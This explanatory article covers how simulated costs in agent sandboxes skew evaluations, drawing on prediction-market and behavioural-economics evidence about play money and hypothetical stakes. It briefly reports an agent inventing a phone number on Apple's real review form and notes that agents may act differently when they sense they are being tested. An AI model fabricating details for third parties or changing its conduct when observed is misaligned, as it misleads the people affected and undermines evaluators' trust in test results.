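# How simulated costs and frictions in sandboxes change the behavior of evaluated agents

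## What a sandbox leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. Asked to order office chairs, it might search several shops, read their delivery terms, fill a cart and pay. Before developers give an agent a real credit card, they test how well it does such work in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent's actions have no effect on the outside world. The money is fake, the shops are copies, and a reset restores everything. This makes testing safe and cheap, but it also removes much of what makes a purchase costly, slow or hard to undo, and the test result may depend on those things.

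The sandbox in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, is typical. A closed environment holds the desktop, the applications and the starting state of the task. The agent runs separately and can only request screenshots and actions. When the agent stops or reaches its limit, a program called a verifier scores the final state or the record of steps. Many services inside a sandbox are mocks, imitations that return prepared or generated replies. For example, a mock payment service might approve every card. Some mocks generate replies with a language model as they run, which saves work but can introduce errors. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that an agent trained on inaccurate replies learns from false rewards.

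Testers have good reasons for leaving things out. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, safety and privacy, and adds that nobody can reproduce a real environment exactly. Repeatability matters most to people who test shopping agents. Live shops change their catalogs and layouts, and a shop that runs A/B tests may serve different pages to different visitors, so two agents tested a week apart may not have faced the same task. To solve this problem, *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a live shop into a resettable imitation for about $60.

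Teams that already run agents rely less on sandboxes. In 75% of the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the team had no benchmark set and instead used A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

### The frictions that go missing

A friction is anything that makes an action cost money, take time or effort, fail, or become hard to undo. Sandboxes commonly lack several of these frictions.

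- Prices and fees, including the cost of running the agent and cleaning up after it. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts supervision, correction, integration and maintenance among the costs that a deployment study must add to a benchmark's figures.
- Limited budgets. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, say that few of their longer test tasks, and none of the shortest, turn on using a scarce resource well.
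- Delay. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's real App Store. The trial cost about $1,000. Writing the app took $25 of that, and 97.5% of the total went on checking, over and over, whether Apple had finished its review. A test that stopped at a working app would have missed nearly the whole bill.
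- Tool failure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists unstable networks, half-loaded pages, unexpected pop-ups and changed data formats, and notes that a longer task has more chances to run into one.
- Irreversibility. A reset undoes any mistake, and very few of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used punish a single error.
- Other people's reactions. A seller can refuse an order and a customer can lose patience. Where a sandbox has people in it at all, language models usually play them, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) separates two problems with that: simulated users act differently from real ones, and automatic scoring disagrees with what real users would have thought of the result.
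- Consequences for third parties. In the App Store trial the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form. In a sandbox no reviewer could ever have dialed it.

A sandbox's omissions can also make an agent look less capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that could do a benchmark task may get stuck on a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, with no one there to help.

### The sim-to-real gap

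Robotics had this problem first: a controller that learns to walk in a simulator often falls over on a real floor. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action based on everything it has seen so far. ψ is any measure of performance, and ψ_s and ψ_r are its values in simulation and in reality. If higher scores are better, a positive G means that the sandbox made the agent look better than it is. The definition requires testers to apply the measure identically in simulation and in reality, a condition they can easily break.

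In *ShopGym*, Savadikar and colleagues ran GPT-5, a model from 2025, on three live shops and on close copies of them, with the same judge scoring both. The agent succeeded on 72.4% of tasks in the copies and 72.7% in the live shops, so G was −0.3 percentage points. This average hides larger errors that cancel. On returns-policy lookups, the agent scored 66.7% on the copies and 44.4% on the real sites, a gap of 22.3 points, probably because the copied policy pages were shorter and cleaner. On long multi-step tasks, the gap was −4.8 points. Also, 26.8% of matched runs ended differently, though some of that must be ordinary variation between runs. The study's shopping tasks end at the cart, so its small G is good evidence about searching and filtering but no evidence about paying. Other comparisons have been less favorable; *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that later studies on live websites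 found agents completing far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into four parts, following the loop an agent goes through at each step. The division comes from robotics.

A sandbox can differ from deployment in observation (what the agent reads), action (what it can do), transition (what happens after it acts) and reward (what counts as a good result). Language is an example of a difference in observation. Most tests use English, and when the instructions switched to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5%. In the typical failure, the model picked the right tool but filled in Chinese values where the software expected English ones. The available actions differ if a sandbox offers one search tool while a deployed agent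 faces two with the same name. Transitions differ when a mock service replies at once but the real one times out or sends half an answer. Rewards differ when a tool has a hidden usage fee, so that a correct answer can cost more than it is worth.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tool-use tasks, which it disturbed in 22 ways. Disturbed observations, such as typos and rewordings, cut accuracy by less than 5%. A failed first tool call, which the model had to recover from, cut it by roughly 30%, and disturbances to the reward cut it by roughly 40%. The models were mostly small and are far behind those of late 2026, so the sizes of these drops will have changed. In this benchmark, costs and response times exist only as text in the tools' names and descriptions, some of it misleading, and no model paid anything. The 40% therefore measures how easily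 labels lead a model to the wrong tool, not how an agent behaves when it is losing money.

### Three ways a missing friction misleads

The four parts identify where a sandbox differs from reality, but not how the difference affects a test result. For example, a company might want an agent to buy forty office chairs for at most $6,000. The sandbox has copies of shops and a mock payment service, and the agent passes if it orders the right chairs at a list price within the limit.

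Suppose the agent finds the right chairs and selects express delivery for $400. The mock adds no delivery charge, and the score ignores it. In deployment the agent would do the same, and the company would pay the fee. This is a scoring error, because the tester saw the agent's true behavior but miscalculated the cost. The tester can easily fix it by going back to the saved logs and adding the fee. But G reflects the error only if ψ takes spending into account. If ψ is just "ordered the right chairs", the agent passes in both the sandbox and deployment, and G is zero.

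Now suppose the agent orders the chairs from five shops at once, compares the final totals and cancels four of the orders. The mock shops accept every cancellation. With real shops, one has already shipped the chairs, another charges a restocking fee, and the bank blocks the card after five large payments in a minute. This is a feasibility error, a strategy that works in the sandbox but would fail outside it. Adding fees to the log afterwards won't fix it, because nobody knows what the agent would have done after the first refusal. The tester has to build the refusals and fees into the sandbox and run the test again.

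The last of these errors is a behavior shift, in which the agent chooses differently because the sandbox presents different costs or seems unreal. Suppose the account balance stays at $10,000 however much the agent buys, one of the sellers is named "Test Vendor 1", and the agent stops comparing prices. With a falling balance and believable sellers, the same model might have kept comparing. This error is the hardest to repair because the log contains choices the agent would not make in deployment. Even the direction of the shift is hard to predict, since an agent that thinks it is being tested could just as well become more careful.

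One run can contain all of these errors, along with measurement mistakes that have nothing to do with friction. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, either because the checker rejected a valid solution or because the task was broken. They looked only at failures, so the share of undeserved passes is unknown. Scores from live sites can also mislead. *Get In, Decide, Prove* observes that an agent on a live site may fail because it lacks the skill or because the shop blocks it or withholds information, and the score does not separate these causes. A tester who finds a large G should check both scorers before blaming a missing cost.

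### Levels and rankings

A buyer may want to know how often an agent will succeed in deployment, or only which of several agents will do best. A sandbox can get the success rates wrong and still rank the agents correctly, as long as the missing frictions hurt every agent about equally.

*WebShop* (2022) is an early paper that tested the same purchasing agents in a sandbox and on live sites. One agent always pasted the whole instruction into the search box and bought the first result. The other two used small language models, one trained to imitate human shoppers and the other given further training by trial and error. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the chosen product fits the request.

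| Agent | Sandbox | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 | 45.8 | 31.7 |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 61.5 | 58.2 |
| Imitation plus trial and error | 62.4 | 65.9 | 62.3 |

The three agents ranked in the same order on every site. Their scores also stayed close to their sandbox scores, except that the rule-following agent lost 14 points on eBay, where the others lost less than two. The likely reason is a friction in eBay's search engine, which sometimes returned nothing for the long queries this agent always sent. If the agent had led by a few points in the sandbox, this drop would have changed the ranking on eBay.

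The sandbox and live scores are less comparable than the table suggests, because a program scored the sandbox runs and people scored the live ones by hand. In a separate check on expert shoppers, hand scoring gave 89.9 and the program gave 81.5, so the difference in scoring could explain some of the apparent gain on Amazon. The interface also blocked every "buy" click, so nobody bought anything.

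Sandbox scores can also track progress over time even when they are too high or too low. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including limited resources, states that are hard to reset and mistakes that cannot be undone. The average task had 3.2 of these factors and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional factor was associated with a success rate about 8% lower than the task's length would predict. Yet on tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This is modestly reassuring for anyone who uses sandbox scores to follow progress, but it is little evidence about tasks with ten or more factors, because the suite had none.

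Real-world trials have the opposite weakness. They show what one agent did under real conditions, but Kapoor and colleagues concede that such trials cannot reliably rank models, because with so few runs, luck in a single run can outweigh the difference between two agents.

### What a price can do to a model

Levels and rankings are usually about capability, or what an agent can do. Missing costs probably distort something else more, namely what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such a tendency a propensity and give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is

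P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the agent's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Success is now likely only while θ lies between a lower bound b_l and an upper bound b_u. The factor A scales the peak to 1. Risk aversion is an example. An agent offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500 does best on average with the 50% chance, which is worth $15. A reckless agent takes the 1% chance, which is worth $5, and a timid one takes the certain $10.

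Frictions change how much caution is best. Checking every seller twice wastes steps if a reset can undo a wrong order, but it saves money if the order is final. So a sandbox can accurately show how cautious an agent usually is and still give the highest score to the wrong level of caution. Many existing propensity tests don't even measure an agent's usual behavior accurately because, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain, the model only has to say what it would do, and its answer has no consequences.

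The standard remedy with human subjects is to pay them, which works, but sometimes the incentives are too strong. Kwa and colleagues gave their human testers bonuses for finishing tasks and for finishing them faster than others, and found that this encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to something that paid better. Measured the same way as the models, these professionals could handle tasks of only about an hour and a half, although their pay covered up to eight hours per task. The researchers attributed much of the shortfall to the incentives.

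A model doesn't personally gain or lose money, so a cost can affect its choices only through its training or through what it is shown, such as a price in a tool description, a shrinking balance, or a refused payment. If a tester replaces play money with real money and every screen stays the same, the model has nothing new to respond to. The sellers might behave differently, however, and the model would then respond to them. Only experiments can settle whether a stake that is merely stated in the prompt affects a model the way a real stake affects a person.

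Human intuitions about which obstacles matter also apply poorly to agents. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, scrambled the file names and made the instructions vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, rose from 34% to 50%. This was apparently because the original instructions mentioned an "AR report" and the model kept searching for those exact words, which were not in the file.

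## Play money and real money in prediction markets

The most obvious change a sandbox makes is to replace real money with fake money, and people tried this with human traders long before anyone tested AI agents. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts on future events. Some markets use cash, while others use play money, a scarce currency that traders can win and lose but can't exchange for cash. Both kinds have often covered the same events, so researchers can compare how well they forecast.

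### From trades to a probability

The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it costs 60 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up, while someone who thinks the chance is 50% sells, which pushes it down. If trading settles at 64 cents, observers read this as a 64% probability.

On Manifold, a popular site built on play money, people trade with a program rather than with each other, as they do on many exchanges. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the program's rule. The program holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, charges about n/(n + y) per yes share for a small purchase, and keeps the product y × n constant. If it starts with 100 of each, the price is 0.50. When a trader spends 10 units on yes shares, the program adds 10 shares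 of each kind to its holdings, then gives the trader 19.1 yes shares to bring the product back to 10,000. It now holds 90.9 yes shares and 110 no shares, so the price has risen to about 0.55. Each further increase takes more currency, so a trader with little of it can't move the forecast far, even though the currency buys nothing elsewhere.

A market price depends on how much money traders bet as well as on what they believe. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses a simplification in which the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by the money behind them. If a trader with $300 thinks an event has an 80% chance and a trader with $100 thinks it has a 40% chance, the price is 70 cents. If the second trader inherits money and bets $900 instead, the price falls to 50 cents, although nobody has learned anything about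 the event.

After the event, researchers can score a forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Under rules of this kind, forecasters expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. One football-forecasting contest used a variant that awarded 100 − 400q² points, where q was the forecaster's probability for the team that lost. Someone who believes that a team has a 70% chance expects 16 points from saying so, 12 from saying 60%, and none from saying 90%. Researchers also check calibration, or whether events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

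### The same events with and without cash

The best-known comparison began when Emile Servan-Schreiber, co-founder of the play-money exchange NewsFutures, challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to bet a bottle of wine that real money would forecast better. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared prices from NewsFutures and TradeSports, a real-money exchange in Ireland, for 208 American football games between September and December 2003, using the last trade before noon on the day of each game. About 100 people traded a typical game on NewsFutures, and the average TradeSports contract attracted $7,530 in trades.

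The favorite won about two games in three on both exchanges. The average probability for the losing team was 0.439 on TradeSports and 0.436 on NewsFutures. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in the football contest against 1,947 people. The play-money prices finished the season 6th and the real-money prices 8th.

A draw can mean that a test was too weak to find a difference. To check, the researchers randomly swapped forecasts between the exchanges 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. The same procedure detected NewsFutures' lead of only 0.007 over the contestants' average forecast, but it found no difference between the exchanges. The two crowds were not just copying the same odds, since their prices differed by 3.4 percentage points on average. Football is an easy test for play money, though, because, as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues concede, the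 press and the betting industry have already done much of the research, and anyone can read it.

*Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) compared the same two exchanges on a wider range of events and found real money significantly more accurate outside sports. According to *Predictive Power of Markets* (Luckner, 2008), the two exchanges did equally well only on team sports (baseball, basketball and hockey), and real money did slightly better on everything else, including tennis, golf, politics and the direction of financial markets. It did so with far less trading, an average of 201 contracts per event against 7,600 on NewsFutures. Rosenbloom and Notz suspected that bookmakers' odds helped traders on both exchanges predict team sports.

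If so, real-money markets should also give better forecasts of film revenues, where public odds are harder to find. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) tested this on 19 films. The play-money forecasts came from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, which gives each new player two million fictitious dollars, and the real-money forecasts came from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange that limits each trader to $500. Error was the gap between forecast and actual revenue, divided by the average of the two. The mean error was 0.31 with play money and 0.41 with real money, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.067).

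The Iowa film markets were a weak example of real-money markets, though. In about half of them, every trader was a business student who had received $5 or $10 to trade with and had to make at least two trades for a course. Only people with a university affiliation could join, which excluded most of the people likely to know how a film would do. The night before *Tears of the Sun* opened, the winning contract cost about 3 cents, so a trader who knew how the film would do could have multiplied their money more than thirty times.

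These studies all compare one exchange with another, so the effect of money is mixed with the effects of differences in users, fees and rules. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) avoids this problem by analyzing 44,169 trades on iPredict, a site that ran both real-money and play-money contracts. Across all contracts, play money looked more accurate, but the difference was not significant. Among contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate.

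Differences in difficulty can produce this kind of reversal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real money has a Brier score of 0.04 on easy events and 0.22 on hard ones, and play money has 0.05 and 0.25. Real money is more accurate on both. But if 80% of the play-money contracts concern easy events and 80% of the real-money contracts concern hard ones, the overall averages are 0.09 for play money and 0.18 for real money. The iPredict comparison, in which real money did better, is probably the best of the older evidence because it held both the platform and the events fixed.

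### Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi

Matched comparisons are still scarce, even though today's platforms list many questions, because two sites rarely define a question in the same way. A project on the funding site Manifund, *comparing forecasting platform accuracy*, found 43 questions with matching criteria on Manifold, the real-money exchange Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus, but its organizers had not finished checking the data. *Calibration City*, by the developer wasabipesto, links 931 markets across those three sites and Kalshi, a regulated US exchange that uses real money. Kalshi had the best overall score, but only by a few percent, and Manifold ranked low. No platform led on every topic.

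Elections have produced contradictory results. firstsigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* scored Manifold above Polymarket and PredictIt, another real-money exchange, for the 2022 US midterms. For the 2024 election, the organizer of a similar contest on Manifold expected Polymarket to win because it had given Trump better odds in nearly every swing state. Neither is strong evidence about the effect of using real money. Races in the same election tend to swing toward the same party, so a platform that leaned slightly toward the Democrats could have done well in 2022 and badly in 2024 with no change in skill.

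A student writing on Manifold (2025) proposed a better design, which would compare Manifold and Polymarket prices on at least 150 unrelated questions, a week before each answer was known. Manifold traders gave a 44% chance that Polymarket would prove significantly more accurate.

Rasooly and Rozzi deliberately distorted prices in play-money markets on Manifold to see whether other traders would correct them. Across 817 markets, they placed random bets in some, moving the price up or down by 5 percentage points, and left the others alone as controls. Traders partly reversed the changes, fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. The researchers then repeated the experiment in a new type of Manifold market, whose currency traders could exchange one-to-one for dollars. The results were broadly similar, so cash didn't obviously make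 traders better at correcting a bad price. However, traders in the original markets could already donate their winnings to charity, so the contrast between play money and real money was smaller than it sounds.

The most forceful recent defense of play money is *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, by Servan-Schreiber (2026), who co-founded NewsFutures and runs Hypermind, another play-money market. Servan-Schreiber writes that "money did not matter at all" in the football experiment and that later evidence has only reinforced this, but mentions neither Rosenbloom and Notz nor the iPredict study. The newer evidence includes a comparison on four political events of 2016 and 2017, among them Brexit and Trump's first victory, in which Hypermind was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than the betting exchange Betfair. But these events had surprised people,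 so the comparison favors whichever market gave the favorites the lowest probabilities.

Hypermind's own accuracy report, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), gives Hypermind a Brier score of 0.119 over 1,141 markets, against 0.165 for 259 markets on Polymarket and 0.199 for 183 on Kalshi. After an adjustment for the mix of topics, the Polymarket and Kalshi scores improve to 0.155 and 0.151. The questions still differ, and the report concludes only that the three platforms are very likely in the same range. Even that conclusion depends on how questions with many possible answers are scored. The report scores each answer on Hypermind separately, which makes low scores easier to get. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives six candidates equal chances averages 0.139 per candidate, compared with 0.25 on a yes-or-no question.

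The report also finds all three platforms well calibrated, to within about 2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 88% of the markets in the Kalshi sample had prices between 45% and 50%. When events are close to coin flips, prices can be well calibrated even if traders know nothing about the individual events.

### Effort, wealth and the traders who set the price

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues offered an explanation for why play-money markets might predict as well as real-money ones. Real money gives people a reason to look for information and to bet more when they are surer. But it also gives more influence to rich traders, who may have inherited their wealth rather than earned it by forecasting well. Traders on a play-money exchange can't add money from outside, so those who have predicted well in the past gain more influence. Some NewsFutures traders had built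 up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

Most of the results fit the idea that real money rewards traders for doing research. Real money had no advantage in football, where information is freely available, but it did have an advantage on events where traders had to find information themselves. The film markets are the exception, but their traders had little at stake and few ways of knowing more than anyone else.

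The wealth explanation has less support. It implies that a play-money market should become more accurate over time, as bad forecasters lose their currency and good ones accumulate it. Gruca and colleagues tested this on the Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecasts for 568 films between 1999 and 2002. The mean error was 0.374, 0.295, 0.331 and 0.363 in successive years, with no significant change. Membership grew from 350,000 to more than a million at around that time, so newcomers may have outweighed the traders with good records. Rosenbloom and Notz argued that play money has the opposite effect, because losing traders stay in the market, whereas in a real-money market they eventually run out of cash and leave. NewsFutures gave more currency to traders who ran low. Hypermind gives no refills and its prices are also accurate, but nobody has run the same market with and without refills.

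Real-money markets, like play-money ones, give more weight to skilled traders, as long as those traders can bet enough to move the price. Crane and Strumpf studied Kalshi's 2024 election markets using trade records the company supplied. People who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and earned the highest returns. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris and earned the lowest returns. Casual traders' bets partly followed the politics of their home area, but this link disappeared among people with more than 100 trades, who provided 93% of the volume.

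PredictIt capped stakes at $850 per contract. In the 2024 presidential race it had a worse Brier score (0.219) than four markets without such a cap (0.166 to 0.185). But the race had one winner, and any market that leaned further toward Trump would have scored better, so the gap is weak evidence that small stakes reduce accuracy. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle, in which PredictIt did best. It was right 93% of the time, against 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. These figures only count how often a market did better than chance, and if the exchanges listed different questions, they have the same weakness as the pooled iPredict comparison.

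Real money also does little to improve forecasts when hardly anyone trades. Kalshi opened markets on 24 House races six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total. A free statistical model from the website FiveThirtyEight forecast those races better than the market did, scoring 0.192 against 0.241 (lower is better).

### Three ways to pay play-money traders

Comparisons between exchanges can't isolate the effect of pay, because people choose where to trade. Luckner avoided this problem by assigning traders to pay schemes at random. During the 2006 football World Cup, 60 students in Karlsruhe traded play money on the last 20 matches, in three separate groups of 20. In the first group, each student received a fixed €50. In the second, the three most successful traders won €500, €300 and €200, and the rest got nothing. In the third, each student's pay was proportional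 to their final play-money balance. Average pay was €50 in all three groups. Every match had three contracts, one for each team and one for a draw, and the correct one paid 100 units.

| | Fixed pay | Prizes for the top three | Proportional pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trades | 1,520 | 962 | 1,319 |
| Matches without any trade | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Matches where the highest-priced outcome occurred | 35% | 45% | 20% |
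| Average sum of the three prices | 97.72 | 102.83 | 53.30 |

Proportional pay is the closest of these schemes to real money, and Luckner expected it to produce the best forecasts, but it produced the worst. Picking one of the three outcomes at random would have been right a third of the time. The prices also didn't make sense as probabilities, because the three didn't add up to about 100.

Luckner attributes the results to fear of losing. In a lottery test before the experiment, nearly three quarters of the students tested preferred safer bets. With proportional pay, every trade could reduce the €50, so buyers offered very little. Sellers accepted because they had to reach a minimum volume each week and didn't want to be left holding a worthless contract. In the tournament, a cautious trader had little hope of a prize, so traders were willing to pay high prices. The students on fixed pay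 had no financial reason to exceed the minimum volume but traded the most, though the difference was not significant.

The best group predicted nine of the twenty matches correctly and the worst predicted four, which is weak evidence for ranking the schemes. The students also had not sought out a betting site. Luckner points out that public real-money markets probably attract people who enjoy risk, and such people might trade well when their own money is at stake. The experiment does make it plausible that real stakes can change how people trade without improving their forecasts.

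### What carries over to agent tests

The lesson that applies most directly to sandboxes is to compare matched tasks. On iPredict, matching the events changed the result. Similarly, if sandbox and deployment tasks differ in difficulty, a team that compares an agent's average scores on the two sets could misjudge the sim-to-real gap and even get its sign wrong. Pairing each sandbox task with its live counterpart, as Savadikar and colleagues did with shops, avoids this problem.

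Traders in the football study bet play money, but they still had something to lose. A NewsFutures trader who bet badly had less to bet with the next day, lost influence over prices, and fell behind in the race for monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. In many sandboxes the agent has nothing to lose, because its balance never falls and each reset wipes out its record. None of the market studies tested people under those conditions, so they don't show that fake money is good enough for testing agents that way. A sandbox closer to NewsFutures would give the agent a limited balance and carry it over between tasks, so that anything wasted on one task would leave less for the next.

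An accurate market price is also little evidence of how well any one trader decides. Kalshi's one-time traders did badly while the price of the presidential contract stayed accurate, because other people could profit by betting against them. If an agent overpays for forty office chairs, no other traders correct its mistake, and the company loses the money. A tester needs to know how a missing cost changes a single decision-maker's choices, which comparisons between exchanges weren't designed to measure. The Karlsruhe experiment comes closer, because it changed only the pay and students traded at very different prices. Laboratory studies measure individual choices directly by asking people to choose with hypothetical payments and then with real ones.

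## How people and language models respond to hypothetical and real stakes

Experimental economists usually pay people according to the choices they make, because people may choose differently when nothing depends on the answer. In *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*, Vernon Smith (1982) described the conditions under which such payments govern behavior. People must want more of the reward, however much they already have (nonsatiation). The reward must depend on what they do, in a way they understand (saliency), so a flat fee for turning up doesn't meet this condition. It must also outweigh other influences on their choices, such as boredom, the effort of thinking or a wish to please the experimenter (dominance).

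An experimenter who meets these conditions knows what the participants are trying to get, but not whether they would act the same way outside the laboratory. Smith called this separate issue parallelism, and held that a result carries over only where the other relevant circumstances are also alike. For example, a student who gambles with $5 in a laboratory may be very careful with a mortgage.

### Lotteries for cash and for nothing

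The best-known test of real against hypothetical stakes is in Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). They gave people a menu of ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries had a 10% chance of the higher prize in the first row, and the chance rose by 10 percentage points with each row. Someone who cares only about average winnings takes the safe lottery in the first four rows and then switches to the risky one. At a 40% chance, the safe lottery is worth $1.76 on average and the risky one $1.60, but at 50% they are worth $1.80 and about $1.98. A more cautious person switches later, so the row where someone switches measures their aversion to risk.

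The participants then faced the same menu with every prize multiplied by 20, 50 or 90, first as a hypothetical question and then for cash. At the largest scale, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. Multiplying the hypothetical prizes changed people's choices little, but they became much more cautious when the larger prizes were real.

In a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) pointed out that everyone had made a low-stakes choice for cash before the high-stakes ones, so the order of the tasks might have caused some of the extra caution. Holt and Laury had repeated the low-stakes menu at the end as a check, and choices had not changed significantly. Harrison and colleagues argued that people might have wanted to be consistent with their first answers. Holt and Laury then collected new data without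 order effects for a reply with the same title, and larger real prizes still made people more cautious than larger hypothetical ones did.

Economists call the difference between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias, and it doesn't always appear. *Framing Decisions* (Kühberger, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Perner, 2002) found that hypothetical choices matched real ones for both small and large payoffs. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments and found that higher pay most often left average performance unchanged, though it usually made results less scattered. Pay improved performance on tasks where more effort gives a better answer, such as recalling items, judging probabilities and clerical work. It also tended to make people less generous and less willing to take risks. So hypothetical questions may be good enough for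 many purposes, but they are a doubtful guide to how people treat large risks, which is the main concern for someone about to hand over a large budget.

### Measuring a model's attitude to risk

A language model doesn't keep what it wins, so researchers can't meet Smith's conditions in the ordinary way. They instead describe stakes in the prompt and see whether the description changes the model's choices. The most detailed study of this kind is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026), from the research organization Rethink Priorities.

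In the basic question, the researchers offered a model a choice between a sure payment and a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances. They varied the sure payment from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one and asked about each payment 50 times. They used the answers to estimate the model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment that it treats as equal to the gamble. A risk-neutral model, which chooses by average payoff alone, has a certainty equivalent of 10 tokens, the gamble's average payoff. A model with a certainty equivalent of 8 tokens gives up 2 tokens on average to avoid the risk.

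To find this point, the researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

P(sure) = σ(β₀ + β₁x)

Here x is the sure payment and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability formula. The model is equally likely to pick either option when β₀ + β₁x = 0, so the certainty equivalent is −β₀/β₁. Suppose a model always gambles when the sure payment is 9 tokens or fewer and always takes the payment when it is 10 or more. The curve then crosses one half midway between 9 and 10, at about 9.5. A score of 9.5 therefore indicates a risk-neutral model that takes the sure payment in a tie. Several current models score exactly 9.5.

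The researchers also measured how much the answers varied for reasons that should not affect them. One of their measures, "sampling stability", is a standard deviation, so a larger figure means a less stable model. It was 0.312 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Opus 5's certainty equivalent also changed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the prompt listed all eleven sure payments together or one at a time, which made no difference to the other three. On these figures Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others.

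Some of the rewordings came close to testing real against hypothetical stakes. One added the sentence "The Tokens are hypothetical", another stated that the tokens were real and would be tallied across rounds, and others called the round a throwaway or said that the tokens would convert to computing credits. The spread across the added sentences was zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 and almost zero for Gemini. However, this figure excludes the fifth of the results that deviated most. The paper doesn't report the result for the sentence about real tokens separately, so it could have been among those excluded.

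Recent models seem to reach stable answers by calculating. The certainty equivalent for OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar divide when they gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that always maximizes average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models and 0.14 for people, though the researchers had probably chosen gambles on which people depart most from maximizing average payoff.

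### From $10 to $10 million

If a model always chose the option with the higher average payoff, the size of the stakes wouldn't matter. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with dollar gambles whose average value V ran from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half of V or one and a half times V, so the smallest paid $5 or $15 and the largest $5 million or $15 million. They report the risk premium, (CE − V)/V, where CE is the certainty equivalent. It is negative for a cautious model and can't fall below −50%, because at −50% the model would be accepting a sure payment equal to the gamble's worst outcome.

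| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about −10% | about −24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about −5% | about −15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about −5% | about −15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about −8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

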